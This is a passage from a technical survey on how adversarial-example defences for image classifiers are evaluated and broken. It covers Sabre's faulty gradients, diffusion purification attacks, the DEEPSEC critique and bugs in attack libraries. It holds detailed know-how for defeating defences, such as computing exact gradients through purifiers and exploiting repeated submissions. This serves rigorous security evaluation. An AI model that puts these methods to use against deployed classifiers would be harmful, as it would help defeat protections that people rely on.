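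Randomness in the defence does not help. If the classifier gives the grey image label *k* with probability $q_k$, and a share $s_k$ of the test images have that label, then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_k q_k s_k \le \max_k s_k$$

because an average of the shares can't exceed the largest share. The limit therefore applies to every model and every defence, whatever happens inside. It is also generous to the defender, since the grey image is only one of the attacker's options and a better attack could push accuracy down to zero.

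Carlini and colleagues had made this argument in 2019, five years before the Sabre paper. They gave a similar limit for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. For the median MNIST digit, the most similar image with a different label is less than 9 away, so claiming robustness at larger distances isn't feasible.

Carlini describes an even stranger result from a defence paper at S&P 2023, which reported an attack success rate of about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5. A limit of 1.0 already lets the attacker replace any image with any other, so raising it further adds nothing. The same paper claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image still couldn't fool the classifier, although nearly all MNIST digits lie entirely within that area.

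An impossible result proves that the evaluation is wrong, but we can't tell from it where the error is or how robust Sabre is at smaller limits. The grey-image argument doesn't work at ε = 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, because a black pixel can't be brightened to 0.5. Measuring Sabre's robustness at that limit required repairing the attack.

### First release: a BPDA wrapper that hid the gradient

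The evaluation code ran Sabre's image processing inside a BPDA wrapper, which uses the real component in the forward pass and a substitute when computing gradients. Carlini removed the wrapper. In simplified form, the change was:

```
before:   transform = BPDAWrapper(model.transform)
after:    transform = model.transform
```

Robust accuracy fell to 0%. The classifier labels every image the same way with or without the wrapper, so the change affected only the attack.

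BPDA is meant for components that have no useful gradient. Sabre's processing had one, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse one. The line of code doesn't specify a substitute. The usual choice is to treat the output as equal to the input, which Carlini and colleagues recommend only when the processing step barely changes the image. A filter that removes part of the image can change it substantially.

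A toy filter shows how this can disable an attack completely. Suppose the filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average. The loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness in the filter's first output pixel and falls by 0.3 per unit in the second. With the wrapper, the attacker applies these two slopes directly to the input, so it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Without the wrapper, the attacker gets the true slope for each input pixel, which is (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = +0.1.

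| | Step on first pixel | Step on second pixel | Change in the average | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the wrapper | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the wrapper | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.002 |

With the wrapper, the attack builds the kind of pattern that the filter erases, so it could take a thousand steps without changing the classifier's input. Sabre's real filter is more complicated, but an attacker still needs the true gradient to find perturbations that survive it.

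The wrapper was easy to mistake for a sign of rigour, because BPDA had broken so many earlier defences.

### Second release: rounding with its slope reversed

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras answered that their first public release of the code was incomplete. The new release contained a step that the paper had not described, which rounds each pixel. The number of decimal places *d* depends on the attacker's limit:

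$$d = \max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1\right),\; 0\right)$$

For MNIST at ε = 0.3, 1.25ε is 0.375 and its logarithm is −0.43, which rounds down to −1. That gives *d* = 0, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. Any ε of 0.08 or more has the same effect. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a common limit for colour photographs, the formula gives *d* = 1, so pixels keep one decimal place.

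Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop PGD. The new code therefore used a "differentiable" rounding function, `diff_round`, whose slope is not zero. But the slope had the wrong sign. A simplified function with the same fault is

$$r(x) = \text{round}(x) - 0.01x$$

The second term is small enough to leave the rounding almost intact, and it gives the function a slope of −0.01.

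| Pixel *x* | Output *r*(*x*) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.0040 | −0.01 |
| 0.44 | −0.0044 | −0.01 |
| 0.49 | −0.0049 | −0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0.9949 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.9940 | −0.01 |

Between 0.40 and 0.60 the output rises by nearly 1, yet the computed slope is negative at each point in the table. If a pixel at 0.44 would fool the classifier by rounding to 1, PGD needs to brighten it. But because the gradient has the wrong sign, PGD darkens the pixel to 0.43, then 0.42, and so on until it reaches the limit, whereas a zero gradient would have left it at 0.44. This happens even though the slope is small, because PGD uses only its sign.

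Carlini's repair was to add a BPDA wrapper around the rounding function, the opposite of the first repair:

```
before:   x = diff_round(x)
after:    x = BPDAWrapper(diff_round)(x)
```

If the substitute again treats the output as equal to the input, the slope becomes +1. Six steps of 0.01 then move the pixel from 0.44 to 0.50, where its rounded value can change. The wrapper is appropriate here because rounding has no useful gradient and the rounded value roughly matches the original.

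Carlini reports that this change reduced robust accuracy to "below baseline levels", where "baseline" is the blog post's term for the model without a defence. On MNIST, some figures stayed above zero because rounding pixels to pure black or white gives some real resistance. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and darken a white one only to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. Only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8 can change value after rounding, and in MNIST these are mostly the grey edges of the pen strokes.

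This resistance comes from a single rounding step that anyone could put in front of any classifier, so it is little evidence for Sabre's filter and reconstruction. It also depends on the original images being almost black and white.

### Third release: eight levels and no gradient

Diallo and Patras then said that the rounding needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, they did not provide the code or describe the change for six weeks, despite six emails and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs. Carlini published the paper and the blog post on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. The new code arrived three weeks later, with about 300 lines of changes that the Sabre paper did not mention.

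This version rounded pixels to eight levels. The gradient through the rounding was zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. Carlini commented out one line during the attack so that the search ran on a version of the model with a usable gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

Rounding left some resistance on MNIST but none here because the pixels of a colour photograph are spread over the whole range of brightness, so some are always close to a boundary between levels. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/7 (about 0.143) apart. A pixel at 0.48 rounds to 0.43, but if an attacker brightens it by 8/255 (about 0.031), it crosses the boundary at 0.50 and rounds to 0.57, which makes the perturbation to that pixel more than four times as large.

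Rounding erases the perturbation in most pixels and enlarges it in the few that cross a boundary, and on average the two effects cancel. If the attacker brightens every pixel by ε and brightness is evenly spread, a share 7ε of the pixels cross a boundary, and each of them jumps by 1/7. The average change after rounding is 7ε × 1/7 = ε, the same as before. The attack becomes patchier, but that may make little difference to a classifier that adds up evidence from thousands of pixels.

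### Fourth release: an attack that helped the classifier

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that, in Sabre's fourth version, the attack's steps raised accuracy. Carlini reversed the steps' sign, and the attack broke the defence.

This failure is more informative than a zero gradient. Random changes mostly cancel out, so steps that consistently raise accuracy must contain information about how the classifier responds to each pixel. Reversing the sign of those steps may be enough to make the attack work.

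The 94% accuracy in the original paper may have had a similar cause, at least in part. The fix there was to restore the true gradient. When the true gradient is available, this is safer than reversing every step, because a substitute gradient may have the wrong sign for some pixels and the right sign for others, and reversal would then break the correct ones.

### The dispute with Diallo and Patras

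Diallo and Patras said Sabre was more accurate under attack than on clean images because it removes noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that an attack that returns each image unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper. Such an attack is obviously weak, so the paper's attacks must be weaker still. The noise explanation is also doubtful because clean images pass through the same processing and should benefit from noise removal too.

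The 83% and the 94% may describe two different classifiers, though this needs checking. The code passes ε to the defence as a setting, and the second release skips its rounding when ε is zero. If the evaluation used zero for clean images and a higher value for attacked ones, accuracy could be higher on the attacked images without contradiction. A fair comparison would use the higher setting for both. A deployed defence would also need one fixed setting, since a defender doesn't know an attacker's limit. Different settings could not explain the result at ε = 0.5, which no classifier can achieve at any setting.

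They also defended leaving the rounding step out of the paper, saying that it was not fundamental to the method and that conference papers have limited space. Carlini accepts that a public release may contain bugs, but argues that if the rounding were unnecessary, the defence would survive without it. The first break showed that it doesn't, so he concludes that readers needed to know about the rounding. Carlini's argument is stronger, because the rounding was missing from both the paper and the first release, and no reader could have reproduced a defence that depended on it.

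The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues define it as one that adapts to the details of the defence and aims to disprove its claims. The tester has to ask why an attack might be failing and then change it, so using a technique that others developed for similar defences is not enough. In the first release, for example, the evaluators used BPDA, a standard tool of adaptive attacks, in a place where it made their attack weaker. They did not try the attack without BPDA, despite the strange results.

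Another disagreement concerned Sabre's threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do. In their talk, Diallo and Patras assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the model. Such an attacker can run a private copy and compute gradients in any way, including with a wrapper removed, a line skipped or a sign reversed. All four of Carlini's changes are of this kind, because they alter how the attacker searches for an image but not the defence that finally classifies it. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker with full knowledge can also use every method available to an attacker with no knowledge. A defence claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge must therefore also resist attacks that use no gradients.

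Carlini used the designers' own code. This avoided the mistake in the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning, which was run against a faulty copy of the defence. But the four versions of Sabre process images differently, and the Sabre paper describes none of the later additions, so it is unclear which code produced the published figures.

### The record since 2024

Carlini blames the reviewing as well as the paper. The impossible accuracy was visible in a figure, so a reviewer could have rejected the paper without running any code. Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences by then and found it odd that so few others tried, given how many people now have the skills. In the post, he offers dinner to the first person to break the next such defence at one of the four top security conferences.

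Carlini last revised the attack paper on 1 July 2024. Neither Diallo and Patras nor the conference appears to have published a correction. The bibliographic database dblp lists Diallo and Patras's paper in the conference proceedings with no note about the breaks. A website that summarises the conference's talks has an "AI review" that calls Sabre "genuinely impactful and well-engineered".

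## Image processing that removes the perturbation: rounding, resizing and diffusion purification

The Sabre defence includes a rounding step, but ordinary image software also rounds and resizes pictures. Either step can erase a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Diffusion purification deliberately erases perturbations by adding random noise to the image and then removing the noise with a neural network. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71% in early tests, but roughly 40 to 48% in tests with better gradients, and lower still if the attacker may submit the same image repeatedly.

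### How rounding and resizing erase a perturbation

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack code usually works with decimals, so saving the attacked image rounds every value. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, the file stores 120. Any change of less than half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, disappears.

An attack with a limit of 8/255 can change each pixel by up to eight levels, so most of the perturbation remains after rounding. The risk of losing it is greater when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, because a larger image spreads the same length over more values, and each value changes less. The table assumes a length of 0.5, spread evenly.

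| Image size | Colour values | Change per value | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 2 levels |
| 224 × 224 (common for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.33 levels | 0 |

On the larger image, the attack vanishes. Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes would survive.

Rounding failed to protect Sabre on colour photographs because some pixels started close to a rounding boundary. Here the original image comes from an 8-bit file, so every pixel starts exactly on a rounding level, as far as possible from a boundary.

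Resizing can erase larger changes. Halving an image's width and height often means replacing each block of four pixels with their average. If the attack changes the four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, the average stays the same. If the signs are random, the average typically moves by 4 levels, or by 2 if the width and height are reduced by a factor of four. An attacker who computes gradients through the resizing step avoids this loss, because the changes to all the pixels in a block then have the same sign.

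### When a lost perturbation counts as robustness

If a test program shrinks images to save memory but the real product accepts them at full size, the resizing alone may cause a low attack success rate. The tester needs to remove the resizing and repeat the test.

If the product shrinks every upload, the test should include that step, because shrinking also weakens real attackers' perturbations. But the low attack success rate then applies only to attackers who ignore the resizing. An informed attacker can include it in the search for a perturbation, and can round each candidate image before checking whether it works.

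A developer may also add processing specifically to remove perturbations, and claim that it resists attackers who know about it. To test that claim, the tester has to attack through the processing, which is harder when the processing changes images more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that JPEG compression and simple blurring leave clean images nearly unchanged, so BPDA's usual approximation, which treats the output as equal to the input, works fairly well on them. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so the same approximation gives a poor gradient.

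### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images in small steps. People mostly use such models to generate pictures from pure noise. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses one as a defence:

1. Add random noise to the input image.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in 100 steps for CIFAR-10.
3. Classify the result.

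The first step computes

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. With a common noise schedule, 100 steps give an $a$ of about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, where a limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise in a typical pixel is therefore about five times as large as the largest allowed perturbation.

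Diffusion purification is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the classifier. Its supporters argue that a diffusion model produces only natural-looking images, so a perturbation can't survive. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reply in *DiffBreak* that the diffusion model is a neural network with exploitable flaws. An attacker can steer it towards a natural-looking image of the wrong thing. The noise added during purification doesn't prevent this, because it mostly cancels out over thousands of pixels.

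GDMP, a guided variant, pulls the image towards the original input during denoising to preserve its content. On CIFAR-10 it purifies each image four times, using 36 steps each.

### Computing a gradient through 100 steps

To attack DiffPure, PGD needs a gradient through every denoising step. If $x_{100}$ is the noisy image and $x_0$ the purified one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{100}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{99}}{\partial x_{100}}$$

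Each factor requires the internal results of one run of the diffusion model. Standard software keeps the results from every run in memory until it has computed the gradient, and for 100 runs of a large network this can take more memory than a graphics processor (GPU) has. Testers have used three main workarounds.

- **The adjoint method** treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient, without storing the internal results. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. DiffPure's designers used it.
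- **The surrogate process** replaces the 100 small steps with, say, 10 larger ones while searching for the perturbation. Standard software can handle the shorter chain. The tester then scores the finished image against the full defence.
- **Gradient checkpointing** saves only the image after each step. Working backwards, the program loads one saved image, reruns that step, computes its derivative and discards the internal results. The gradient is exact as long as each rerun matches the original step.

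Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing roughly doubled running time but kept memory use constant, however many steps the defence took.

Even so, these tests take a lot of computation. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used 200 attack steps, averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications per step, and ran the diffusion model 100 times per purification, for a total of 400,000 runs per image. *Keep It Real* tried training a separate network to imitate a purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. Most of the results below therefore come from only a few hundred images.

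### What better gradients revealed

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) re-tested several defences with a different gradient method. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate process. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

They also tested SODEF, a defence that had relied on the adjoint method but has no diffusion model. The undefended classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% because the gradient was faulty. With gradients computed directly, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

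Later teams used checkpointing and obtained similar results for DiffPure. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The classifiers and scoring rules differ slightly between rows, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradient method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing | 45.83% |
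| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | 41.76% |

Li and colleagues also tried doubling the number of attack steps or the number of random purifications. Neither change made the attack stronger, which suggests that it had already converged.

Du and colleagues re-ran the adjoint attack on 100 images and classified each finished image from 50 purifications instead of one. Accuracy was 93.33% without the attack and 91.67% with it, so the attack had almost no effect. The original evaluation had reported a drop to about 71%. Part of that drop may have come from unlucky noise, since a single purification sometimes spoils an image even without an attack.

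The largest change came from a related defence that uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image is. The defence adjusts the image in 1,500 small, partly random steps to make it more natural. An evaluation with BPDA had reported 54.90% robust accuracy, but Du and colleagues reduced it to 6.08% with exact gradients.

They first had to retrain the energy-based model with a smoother activation function. Each step of the defence follows the slope of the network's score, so the derivative of a step depends on how that slope changes. The original network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant almost everywhere, and the exact gradient treats every step as if it left the image unchanged, as BPDA does. The 6.08% was therefore measured on the retrained version. But the two versions had similar accuracies under BPDA, 49.8% and 53.5%, so the original is probably weak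 too.

Checking whether an indirect attack beats the direct one, a familiar way to spot a faulty direct attack, would probably not have exposed the adjoint attack's weakness. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers, using three attacks that only query the model and one that reuses images built to fool the undefended classifier. Accuracy stayed between 91 and 93%, compared with 93.93% on clean images, so even a badly weakened direct attack can look strong by comparison.

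### Gradient faults that DiffBreak identified

Checkpointing should give exact gradients, but teams using it reached different results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, reported higher accuracies than the other teams. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attacks and described five faults. They measured the size of most of these faults on a single CIFAR-10 image.

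1. **Too few random purifications.** Earlier attacks averaged the gradient over 10 to 20 purifications. The average kept getting steadier up to about 64.
2. **Mismatched times.** The diffusion model needs to know how far denoising has progressed. A widely used software library stores this time in one number format, while checkpointing code may recompute it in another. The rounding differences build up, and over DiffPure's 100 steps the error became as large as the gradient itself. Kassis and colleagues infer that several earlier attacks had this fault.
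3. **Different randomness on the way back.** Some guided defences use random numbers in their guidance, so the rerun has to repeat the same ones. The software may also choose a different calculation routine for the rerun, but the resulting error was less than 0.01%.
4. **Missing guidance gradients.** In GDMP, the input affects the result both through the noisy image and through the guidance. Earlier attacks ignored the second route. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attack has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't allow by default.
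5. **A mismatched surrogate.** The code for *DiffHammer*, an attack published in 2024, denoised the image in steps of one size but computed gradients as if the steps had been twice as large.

The fourth fault, ignoring the guidance gradients, can disable an attack entirely. MimicDiffusion, a newer defence, starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. If the attack ignores the guidance, no gradient reaches the input and the attack can't find a useful direction. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the guidance gradients included, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single wrong answer counted as a failure.

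The next table compares earlier figures with those that Kassis and colleagues obtained after their corrections. The scoring rules matter because some give the attacker many more chances than others.

| Defence | An attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong on | Earlier accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | One purification of the final image | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | Any of 20 purifications of the final image | 56.25% | 30.86% |
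| GDMP | Any of 20 purifications of the final image | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| DiffPure | Any of 10 purifications after any attack step | 31.05% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | Any of 10 purifications after any attack step | 36.91% | 7.03% |

The first three of the earlier figures are for the attack by Liu and colleagues. The last two come from *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, but Kassis and colleagues swap them by mistake. In the last two rows, the corrected test also used a different attack program, so better gradients may not account for the whole drop.

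Against DiffPure with a single purification, Kassis and colleagues' corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate process had a year earlier. But Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps and Lee and Kim used 200, so these results don't show which gradient is better. In a direct comparison under majority voting, the exact gradient worked better, lowering accuracy to 39.45% compared with 43.75% for the surrogate.

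The faults also affect a dispute about why purification is hard to attack. Wang and colleagues argue that different random purifications have different weaknesses. If brightening a pixel helps the attack against half of them and darkening it helps against the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is zero. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and concentrates on those. It beat the standard attack in their tests, but those tests used the mismatched surrogate.

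With corrected gradients and majority voting, the selective attack broke only three more of the 256 images than the standard one on DiffPure, and did clearly worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues conclude that it offers no advantage. However, when one wrong answer was enough for an attack to succeed, the selective attack broke 18 more DiffPure images than the standard one. They attribute this to random variation, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

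### The risk of repeated submissions

The second flaw in the early tests was that they purified each finished image once. Because the noise is random, the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. An attacker trying to get past a face check at login, for example, needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the defence draws new noise every time, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

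$$1-(1-q)^N$$

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A login system can block a user after ten attempts, but a spam filter often can't because the sender may use a new account each time.

The formula applies to a single image, not to an average over many. Wang and colleagues found that, with DiffPure, unattacked images were classified correctly in 90.98% of purification runs. If every image had the same 9.02% chance of failure, only 39% would be classified correctly in all ten runs. In fact, 76.56% were, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of images. Under attack, 46.3% of the images gave mixed results over ten runs, so the result of a single test on one of those images depends largely on chance.

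The 76.56% is also the right baseline for a test that allows ten attempts, because nearly a quarter of images fail such a test with no attack. Kassis and colleagues compare their results with clean accuracy from a single purification, 89.06%, which makes the attack look more damaging than it was.

Their strictest test also allows more than ten attempts. Like Wang and colleagues, they check ten new purifications after every attack step and count the attack as successful at the first misclassification, which allows up to 1,000 attempts over 100 steps. If an image had a 0.1% chance of being misclassified each time, the attack would be counted as successful with a probability of 63%, though an attacker who then submitted the image ten times would succeed only about 1% of the time. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to stopping at the first misclassification. When they saved the images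 from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, and classified each one from 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that DiffAttack's designers had reported.

A defender can reduce the risk by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of purifications of an image. With 11 purifications, the majority vote is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the attack raises the error rate to 60%, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time. Voting therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but protects only images that the classifier usually gets right after purification.

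### How much robustness remains

With exact gradients and a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP kept 32.81%. On the larger images of ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% accuracy for DiffPure with two classifiers, whereas its designers had reported 41% and 44%. So purification provides some protection against small perturbations, but much less than DiffPure's designers claimed.

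Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack without a fixed limit per pixel. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less effectively, and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep the changes hard to notice. Even with majority voting, no purified classifier kept more than 3.13% accuracy. This matters to developers who expect purification to stop any change that people wouldn't notice. It is consistent with the results at a fixed ε, because the attacker is allowed to make different changes.

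The protection that remains seems to come mainly from randomness. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use, most of its robustness disappeared. They also compared a version that uses randomness both when adding noise and when removing it with one that uses randomness only when adding noise. Knowing the added noise was enough to break the second version but not the first. A real attacker usually can't predict these random numbers, so the randomness does provide protection. But these results give little support to the idea that the diffusion model removes the perturbation.

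Adversarial training is stronger than diffusion purification against the attacks it trains on. In Li and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained networks kept 64 to 71% accuracy at ε = 8/255, while DiffPure kept 42.2%. Against an attack that concentrates its changes in fewer pixels, which these networks had not trained on, they kept 8 to 12% and DiffPure kept 44.3%. Wang and colleagues found that adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier usually made it less robust.

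Newer purifiers have made modest gains. ADBM, which Li and colleagues trained specifically to remove adversarial perturbations, reached 47.7% in the same comparison. *NADD* (2026) presents another purifier and tests it with the surrogate process, which the paper calls the most precise approximation available. Exact gradients produced a stronger attack on DiffPure than the surrogate did, so NADD's reported robust accuracy may be a few points too high.

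*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses exact gradients to test purifiers for agents that shop on web pages, and checks whether the attacks ran for long enough. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. A further check on ten pages raised the perturbation limit to 128/255, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The two purifiers still had accuracies of 30 and 35%, which suggests the attack worked only if a guess would be right about a third of the time.

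## Faulty attack code in research libraries

Many researchers test their defences with attacks from a software library instead of writing their own. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) present their library as a protection against weak home-made attacks. They write that researchers who use it "can be assured" that a high accuracy means a robust model. But a fault in a library's attack code weakens the attack in every paper that uses that code.

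### DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at S&P in 2019. They rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences in a common format, ran them against each other, and concluded that the leading defences were all "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that most of these defences offer no robustness against the best known attacks, and that DEEPSEC's evaluation had failed to show this.

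The first was the design of the experiment. DEEPSEC built every adversarial image on an undefended network and then replayed it on the defended ones, so no attack computed a gradient through a defence. Replayed images sometimes fool a second network, so these attacks were not completely disabled. But an attacker with full access would search for adversarial images on the defended network itself.

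Replay also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DEEPSEC replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended network. Out of 1,000 images, this left 134 for an attack called LLC and all 1,000 for a stronger one called ILLC. On an adversarially trained network, 39% of LLC's replayed images succeeded and 16.3% of ILLC's did. This made LLC look better, although it had only about 52 successes and ILLC had 163.

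The second reason was faulty attack code. The table compares DEEPSEC's success rates on MNIST with those that Carlini expected.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Expected | Basis for the expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one large step) | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA (few pixels) | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM (repeated steps) | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published result |
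| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published result |

The FGSM comparison is the most informative because both versions attacked the same network. An early draft of Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* says he first made the comparison by copying DEEPSEC's trained network into a format that CleverHans could attack. He checked that the copy gave the same answers with the same confidence on every image. CleverHans's FGSM fooled the copy 61% of the time, and the same adversarial images also fooled the original network 61% of the time. The network was therefore not especially robust, and the fault had to be in DEEPSEC's attack. The draft does not identify the faulty line.

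FGSM has no random step, so it should give the same result each time on the same network and images. But when Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. DEEPSEC's published results had no error bars, and many of the differences between attacks were too small to be meaningful given that much variation.

Carlini examined four of DEEPSEC's attack implementations and one of its defences, and found a serious flaw in each. The defence was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. DEEPSEC used a smaller network than they recommend, trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed clean images into the training set. It then ranked this version below a weaker form of adversarial training.

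Carlini (2019) criticised DEEPSEC's use of replay on GitHub, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The DEEPSEC team replied that their paper had stated its assumption that the attacker knows the network but is unaware of any defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Users could also attack most of the defended networks directly by swapping in a different model file. Carlini replied that the paper's abstract and conclusions should also state this restriction, as a conference speaker had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

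The team was right that no adaptive attack is provably the best, but this does not justify replay. Running an unmodified attack directly on the defended network takes no special skill, and the team said it only required swapping a file.

### Six failures and how to detect them

Carlini found DEEPSEC's faults by hand. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) wanted to automate this kind of checking. Their paper, *Indicators of Attack Failure*, lists six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and gives a measurable signal and a repair for each.

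1. **Shattered gradients.** Defensive distillation and thermometer encoding both have them. The signal is a gradient of exactly zero, or an error when computing it. The repair is BPDA.
2. **Stochastic gradients.** Pintor and colleagues also count a loss that is not random but jumps about between almost identical images. The check computes the loss for 100 random images within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the original, and raises an alarm if they differ from the original's loss by 10% or more on average. The repair is to average over many random versions of the image.
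3. **Implementation errors.** The attack finds an adversarial image but returns a different one. The signal, which Pintor and colleagues call "silent success", is that an earlier image in the search fools the model and the last one doesn't. The repair is to return the best image.
4. **Non-converging attack.** The attack stops while it is still improving. The check tracks the best loss so far, and raises an alarm if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. The repair is to take more steps or larger ones.
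5. **Non-adaptive attack.** The attack searches on a substitute model that lacks part of the defence. The signal is an image that fools the substitute but not the real model. The repair is to include every part of the defence in the search.
6. **Unreachable misclassification.** The search gets stuck in a region where the loss is flat. The signal is that the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation, when it could simply turn the image into a picture of something else. The repair is to use a different loss.

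DEEPSEC tested defences only with images that had already fooled the undefended network. Each time a defence withstood one, the attack had worked on the undefended network but failed on the defended model, which would have set off the fifth alarm.

The first two checks come before the main attack because running it would waste time if either one failed. These two checks and the sixth need only about ten images.

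### Finding an adversarial image and returning another

The third failure had not been reported before, although it affected some of the most widely used attack code. In this made-up example, PGD attacks a photograph of a cat for five steps. The margin is the network's score for "cat" minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means the attack has worked.

| Step | Margin | Network's answer |
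|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 2.0 | Cat |
| 1 | 1.1 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.3 | Cat |
| 3 | −0.4 | Dog |
| 4 | −0.1 | Dog |
| 5 | 0.2 | Cat |

The attack succeeds at steps 3 and 4, but the program returns the image from step 5. The harness classifies that image as a cat and records that the network withstood the attack. If the same attack had run for only three steps, the harness would have counted it as a success.

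A search can leave a good region because PGD with a fixed step size moves every pixel by the same amount even when a smaller step would be better, so it may overshoot. A jagged loss can also send it in the wrong direction. The PGD formula defines each step but not which image to keep, and the simplest program keeps the last. The repair takes a few lines:

```
before:   for i in range(steps):
              x = step(x)
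          return x

after:    best = x
          for i in range(steps):
              x = step(x)
              if margin(x) < margin(best):
                  best = x
          return best
```

Pintor and colleagues found the fault in the PGD code of what they call the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It caused no silent successes on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. But on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with a deliberately discontinuous function, the attack had found and discarded an adversarial image for 23% of the test images. Counting those as successes would have lowered the reported robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

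On a defence that randomly transforms each image, 33% of images were silent successes, about the same as the share that counted as robust (32%). Some of these successes may have been luck, as with diffusion purification, so the tester should classify the chosen image again with new random draws. k-Winners-Take-All is not random, so a discarded image that fooled it once would fool it every time.

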